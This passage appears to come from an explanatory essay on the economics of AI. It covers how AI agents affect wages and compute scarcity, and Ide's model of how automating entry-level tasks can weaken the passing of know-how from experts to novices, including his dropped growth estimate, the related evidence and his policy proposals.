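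The wage also depends on how many referrals a person can handle, and the evidence on this is also weaker than it looks. Merali reported that a year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by 8%. But the calculation places people without AI at the starting date, so it mixes the effect of newer models with the effect of having AI at all. Among people who had AI, ten times more training compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

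### When the higher wage disappears

The favorable case in the appendix example raises the wage by only about 5%, and it depends on several things staying as they are.

Wages can fall if the improvement makes compute scarce. If each referral takes a tenth of a person's time, she supervises about 17 agents before the improvement and 34 after it, so 25 units of compute per person are no longer enough. Some people then have no agents to supervise. They do the work themselves and ask AI when they get stuck, which earns them about 0.75 by the formulas in the first version of *The Turing Valley*. Competition lowers everyone else's wage from 3.33 to the same level, and the owners of compute collect the difference.

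Making AI easier to use carries the same risk. It raises wages while compute is abundant, but it also lets each person supervise more agents, until there are too few agents for everyone. Ide and Talamàs concluded that governments worried about labor income might want to keep compute plentiful.

The gain in wages also depends on the price of a solved problem staying about the same. AI alone goes from solving 40% of problems to solving 70%, so output rises by well over half. If the extra supply lowers the price of a solved problem by just over 5% relative to the prices of the things people buy, the gain in wages disappears. It would also disappear if people lost the ability to solve about 5% of the problems that still need them.

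Finally, some problems must remain that only humans can solve. Once none remain, a person's time is worth no more than an agent's, as in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In the first version of *The Turing Valley*, wages then rise again as AI improves, because people who do the work themselves can consult a better AI. But in the appendix example, with ten referrals per person, even a perfect AI would bring the wage back to only 0.93, compared with 3.33 at the start.

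## What happens to young workers when AI takes entry-level tasks?

Young workers may keep their jobs and still learn less, because more of them end up working for weaker experts. This is the central claim in the current version of Ide's solo paper, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). His models with Talamàs take what people know as given, but here he asks how each generation acquires its know-how and what happens when AI does the routine work on which juniors used to learn. In the model, output rises at first but can then grow more slowly.

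Ide first posted the paper in July 2025 and has since rebuilt the model. The account below follows the June 2026 version, except where noted.

### How one generation teaches the next

In the model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert runs a project made up of routine tasks, with machines doing some of them and novices doing the rest. A novice picks up the expert's tacit knowledge by working beside them, and in the next period is as good as the expert was.

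There is one novice for every expert, but each project needs more than one novice, so some experts find nobody to work for them. The best experts get their teams first, because they produce more with the same number of people and because novices will accept lower pay to learn from them. The weakest experts drop out, and each of the others trains several successors. Average skill rises from one generation to the next even if nobody invents anything.

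When AI takes over some routine tasks, each project needs fewer novices. The best experts hire fewer of them, and the rest work for experts who previously had no team, so every novice still has a job but fewer learn from the best experts.

An invented example with four experts and four novices shows the effect. The experts have skills of 16, 4, 2 and 2, and a project's output equals its expert's skill. Each project needs two novices, so the two best experts hire all four and together produce 20. AI then replaces one novice per project and raises each project's output by a quarter. Each project now needs only one novice, so all four experts can run projects, and together they produce 30. These figures exclude the cost of the AI.

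| | Output now | Skills of the next generation | Output of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 16, 16, 4, 4 | 32 |
| With AI | 30 | 16, 4, 2, 2 | 30 |

The present generation gains 10 and the next one loses 2, because the best expert has trained one successor instead of two.

In this small example, growth would soon stop even without AI, once everyone had a skill of 16. The model assumes that skill in the first generation has no upper limit, so there is always somebody better to learn from and growth continues. In an appendix, Ide limited the first generation's skills but let experts draw new ideas from an unlimited pool, and long-run growth was the same.

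### Why wages do not cover the value of learning

Novices have no savings, and banks will not lend against know-how that nobody can inspect or seize. Novices can therefore pay for training only by accepting a lower wage, and the wage cannot fall below zero. Because novices cannot pay for all they learn, experts do not fully take the loss of training into account when they buy machines.

Suppose a novice could earn 80,000 over two years in an ordinary first job, or train with a leading expert and add 300,000 to her later income. She would work for the expert for nothing, because she would still come out 220,000 ahead. But if a machine makes his project worth 50,000 more than her free labor does, he buys the machine. She would gladly pay him 60,000 to keep her place if she had the money.

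In the model, more novices want to work for the best experts than those experts can take, even at a wage of zero. The most valuable learning is therefore also the most underpriced. Novices who miss out will also have less to teach the next generation.

In the September 2025 version, Ide concluded from a similar argument that the market automates more entry-level work than is good for society. In the April 2026 abstract, he omits this conclusion and says instead that better automation can reduce growth and welfare. This still implies some market failure, since an economy that used its technology well could choose not to use harmful automation.

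### From novices per expert to the growth rate

In the long run, growth in the model depends on only two numbers:

growth factor per generation = (novices per expert)^θ

The exponent θ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. Suppose θ is one half and each active expert trains two novices. The better half of the experts then train the whole next generation. Dropping the bottom half raises the lowest skill by 41%, and all other skills rise in proportion. If AI cuts the number of novices per expert to 1.5, the best two thirds of experts do the training, and skills rise by only 22%. With 20 years to a generation, annual growth falls from 1.7% to 1.0%, and it would stop entirely if each expert trained only one novice.

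The formula holds only if a few people are enormously more skilled than the rest. If skill were distributed more like height, growth from copying the best would fade in the long run with or without AI, so automation could not reduce long-run growth. This assumption seems less secure than the idea that juniors learn from seniors, which hardly anyone would dispute.

Ide's extensions identify several cases in which AI does less harm or none. If AI takes only routine tasks that teach nothing, long-run growth doesn't change, because growth depends on the tasks that bring novices into real contact with an expert. AI may also save the expert's time. If an expert who used to run one project with two novices can now run two projects with 1.5 novices each, the expert trains three people instead of two, and growth rises.

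New ideas can also make up for lost training. In another extension, each expert draws some new ideas from a pool that improves over time, and the growth factor becomes (novices per expert × (1 + ideas per expert))^θ. A fall from 2 novices per expert to 1.5 then leaves growth unchanged if ideas per expert rise from 2 to 3. Ide derived this formula for an economy that is already growing steadily and did not prove that the economy would reach steady growth.

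In the model, the technology that helps most creates new tasks for novices. But some experts will eventually go back to the old way of working if the technology lowers output per novice. For example, if the new tasks raise the number of novices per project from two to three, each project must produce at least 50% more to prevent this.

### The growth estimate that Ide dropped

In the paper's September 2025 abstract, Ide estimated that automating entry-level work would lower annual US per-capita growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. He was still using that abstract when he presented the paper at Luohan Academy that November. The June 2026 version contains no such estimate, so the figure may not reflect his current view.

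| | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can novices tell who the best experts are? | No | Yes |
| How does automation reduce learning? | Novices do fewer tasks and meet fewer experts | Novices keep their jobs, but fewer work for the best experts |
| Loss of annual growth | 0.05 to 0.35 points | No estimate |
| AI co-pilots | A section of their own | Not covered |

The estimate is still worth understanding, because it shows which assumptions matter. Ide called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and not a forecast. The formula was:

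loss in points per year = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is annual growth before AI, which he set at 2%, the US average over 150 years. T is the length of a career stage, 20 years, and θ is one half. The share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, a, was 5% in the cautious case and 30% in the aggressive one. He based a middle case of 15% on a World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 employers, who expected machines to do 34% of tasks by themselves in 2030, up from 22%.

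The remaining input, x, is the share of growth that comes from people learning from one another. Ide set it at 65%. He averaged two estimates of the share of growth that comes from technology spreading between countries, 40% and 25%, and then doubled the result to include learning within a country. He assumed that this learning contributes as much as the spread between countries, though nobody has measured its contribution.

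The results are sensitive to these choices. Lowering θ from one half to 0.28, a value from another study, reduces the loss in the aggressive case from 0.35 points to 0.10. Keeping θ at one half and setting x to 80% raises the loss to 0.54 points.

The way x enters the formula is also a problem. Growth of 2% a year multiplies output by 1.49 over 20 years, and the formula takes 65% of that whole factor, giving 0.97. Without new ideas, the economy would therefore shrink slightly over that period, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that learning produces most of its growth. If learning alone produced 65% of the 2%, or 1.3% a year, the same formula would give losses of 0.10 to 0.66 points, about twice the published range.

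Ide also compared these losses with other economists' forecasts of AI's immediate gains, assuming that AI arrives in 2035. In the cautious case, the initial 0.71% gain in output is gone by 2050, and output in 2100 is 2.7% lower than it would have been without AI. In the aggressive case, the initial 7% gain is gone by 2055, and output in 2100 is 14% lower. If new junior jobs appear after 20 years, growth recovers, but the know-how lost in the meantime cancels the initial gain almost exactly in the aggressive case and slightly more than cancels it in the cautious one. These figures exclude any speedup in innovation from AI, which could easily outweigh a loss of a third of a percentage point in annual growth.

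### Co-pilots and the motive to learn

In the 2025 version, Ide also asked whether a co-pilot could replace the know-how that experts never acquired. As in his work with Talamàs, the co-pilot helps those who know least, here the experts who learned little as novices.

It also makes learning less worthwhile. Suppose a novice will have a skill of 4 if she coasts through her first job and 12 if she works hard at learning from her seniors, and she thinks the effort is worthwhile only if it raises her skill by more than 3. Without a co-pilot, she makes the effort because it gains her 8. If a co-pilot will later give her a skill of 10 anyway, the effort gains her only 2, so she coasts. She ends up with a skill of 10 instead of 12, and the next generation has nobody with a skill of 12 to learn from.

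The damage depends on the co-pilot being opaque. Ide assumed that a novice who watches an expert use it learns only to ask the AI. If she could understand the reasons for its advice, she would pick up its knowledge as she does a human expert's, and would still have a motive to learn. He therefore wanted governments to promote explainable AI, and pointed out that suppliers have a reason not to offer it, since customers who learn from a product need it less.

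In that version, very cheap machines could start a downward spiral. Each generation of experts knew less, so novices had less to gain from working for them and asked for higher wages, which led experts to buy still more machines. A co-pilot limited how far expertise could fall, but it also meant that an economy needed more know-how at the start to avoid the spiral. Ide was most worried about AI that improves quickly, leads people to stop learning from one another, and then stalls.

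### Fewer junior jobs, or less learning?

The best-known evidence on junior jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll data by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, summarizes the result in *Learning by Doing* (2025), a response to Ide's paper. It reports that since 2022, employment growth among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI has lagged 13% behind that of peers in less exposed fields, while employment among experienced workers in the exposed jobs has held steady or grown.

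In 2025, Ide described this gap between two groups as a 13% fall in employment, but the gap can widen without any fall in total employment. If a graduate becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, one group has one fewer worker and the other has one more, so the gap grows while the total stays the same.

Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum (2025) used résumés and job postings to study firms that adopted generative AI. According to Garicano's summary, junior employment at these firms fell mainly because hiring slowed, while more existing employees were promoted. The juniors who were hired may therefore be learning as much as before, or being promoted before they have learned enough. In their job-postings study, Berger and colleagues found an 18% drop for entry-level white-collar jobs in exposed occupations. The June 2026 version of Ide's paper cites research finding falls of 9%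 and 16% in junior employment.

Other studies disagree. According to Ide, Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis (2025) found that younger workers' employment and wages rose as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and his coauthors think the data were too coarse to show the losses. In Brazil, Gustavo de Souza (2025) found that AI replaced people in low-wage office jobs but helped young and inexperienced workers in production.

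None of these studies measures learning. Ide says in the latest version of his paper that the studies do not track where juniors end up, which his model now depends on. Fewer junior jobs in exposed occupations would fit the model if the missing juniors were working under weaker experts elsewhere, but not if they had found equally good teachers in another field. Since the model keeps every novice employed, stable junior employment would not refute it.

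The evidence on lost learning is older and comes from a few professions. Matt Beane, who studies how people acquire skills at work, found that surgical residents got much less practice once senior surgeons began operating with robots. One chief of surgery told him that new surgeons "haven't had any experience doing it." This is close to the mechanism in the 2025 version, but it involved surgical robots rather than AI, and Beane's finding does not show that residents moved to worse teachers. Good evidence also shows that first jobs matter. Economists who start at higher-ranked institutions because they graduate in a good year for the job market publish more throughout their careers, and people who graduate in a recession earn less for years. A direct test of the current model would follow juniors from one employer to the next, record whom they worked under, and measure how well they later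 did the senior job.

### What Ide recommends

In the 2025 version, Ide proposed subsidies for mentoring and training, taxes to discourage excessive automation of entry-level work, and support for AI that assists people instead of replacing them. For example, a tool that catches novices' mistakes makes them cheaper to supervise, so experts hire more of them, and both output and learning rise. In the 2026 abstract, he emphasizes technology that lets the most productive experts take on more novices, for instance by creating new tasks for people.

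In the 2025 model, a government could judge the success of its policy roughly by how much work novices were doing. That measure could mislead it in the 2026 model, where growth could fall even if every young person stayed employed, because growth depends on how many of them work for the best people.

One objection is that today's know-how may not be worth preserving if AI makes it obsolete. In the 2025 version, Ide replied that AI systems are opaque and sometimes wrong, so people would still need judgment gained from experience to decide when an AI's work is good enough. This reply is reasonable if AI makes mistakes that an experienced person can spot, but it becomes less convincing as those mistakes get rarer. It also doesn't settle whether people need years of entry-level work to learn to spot them.
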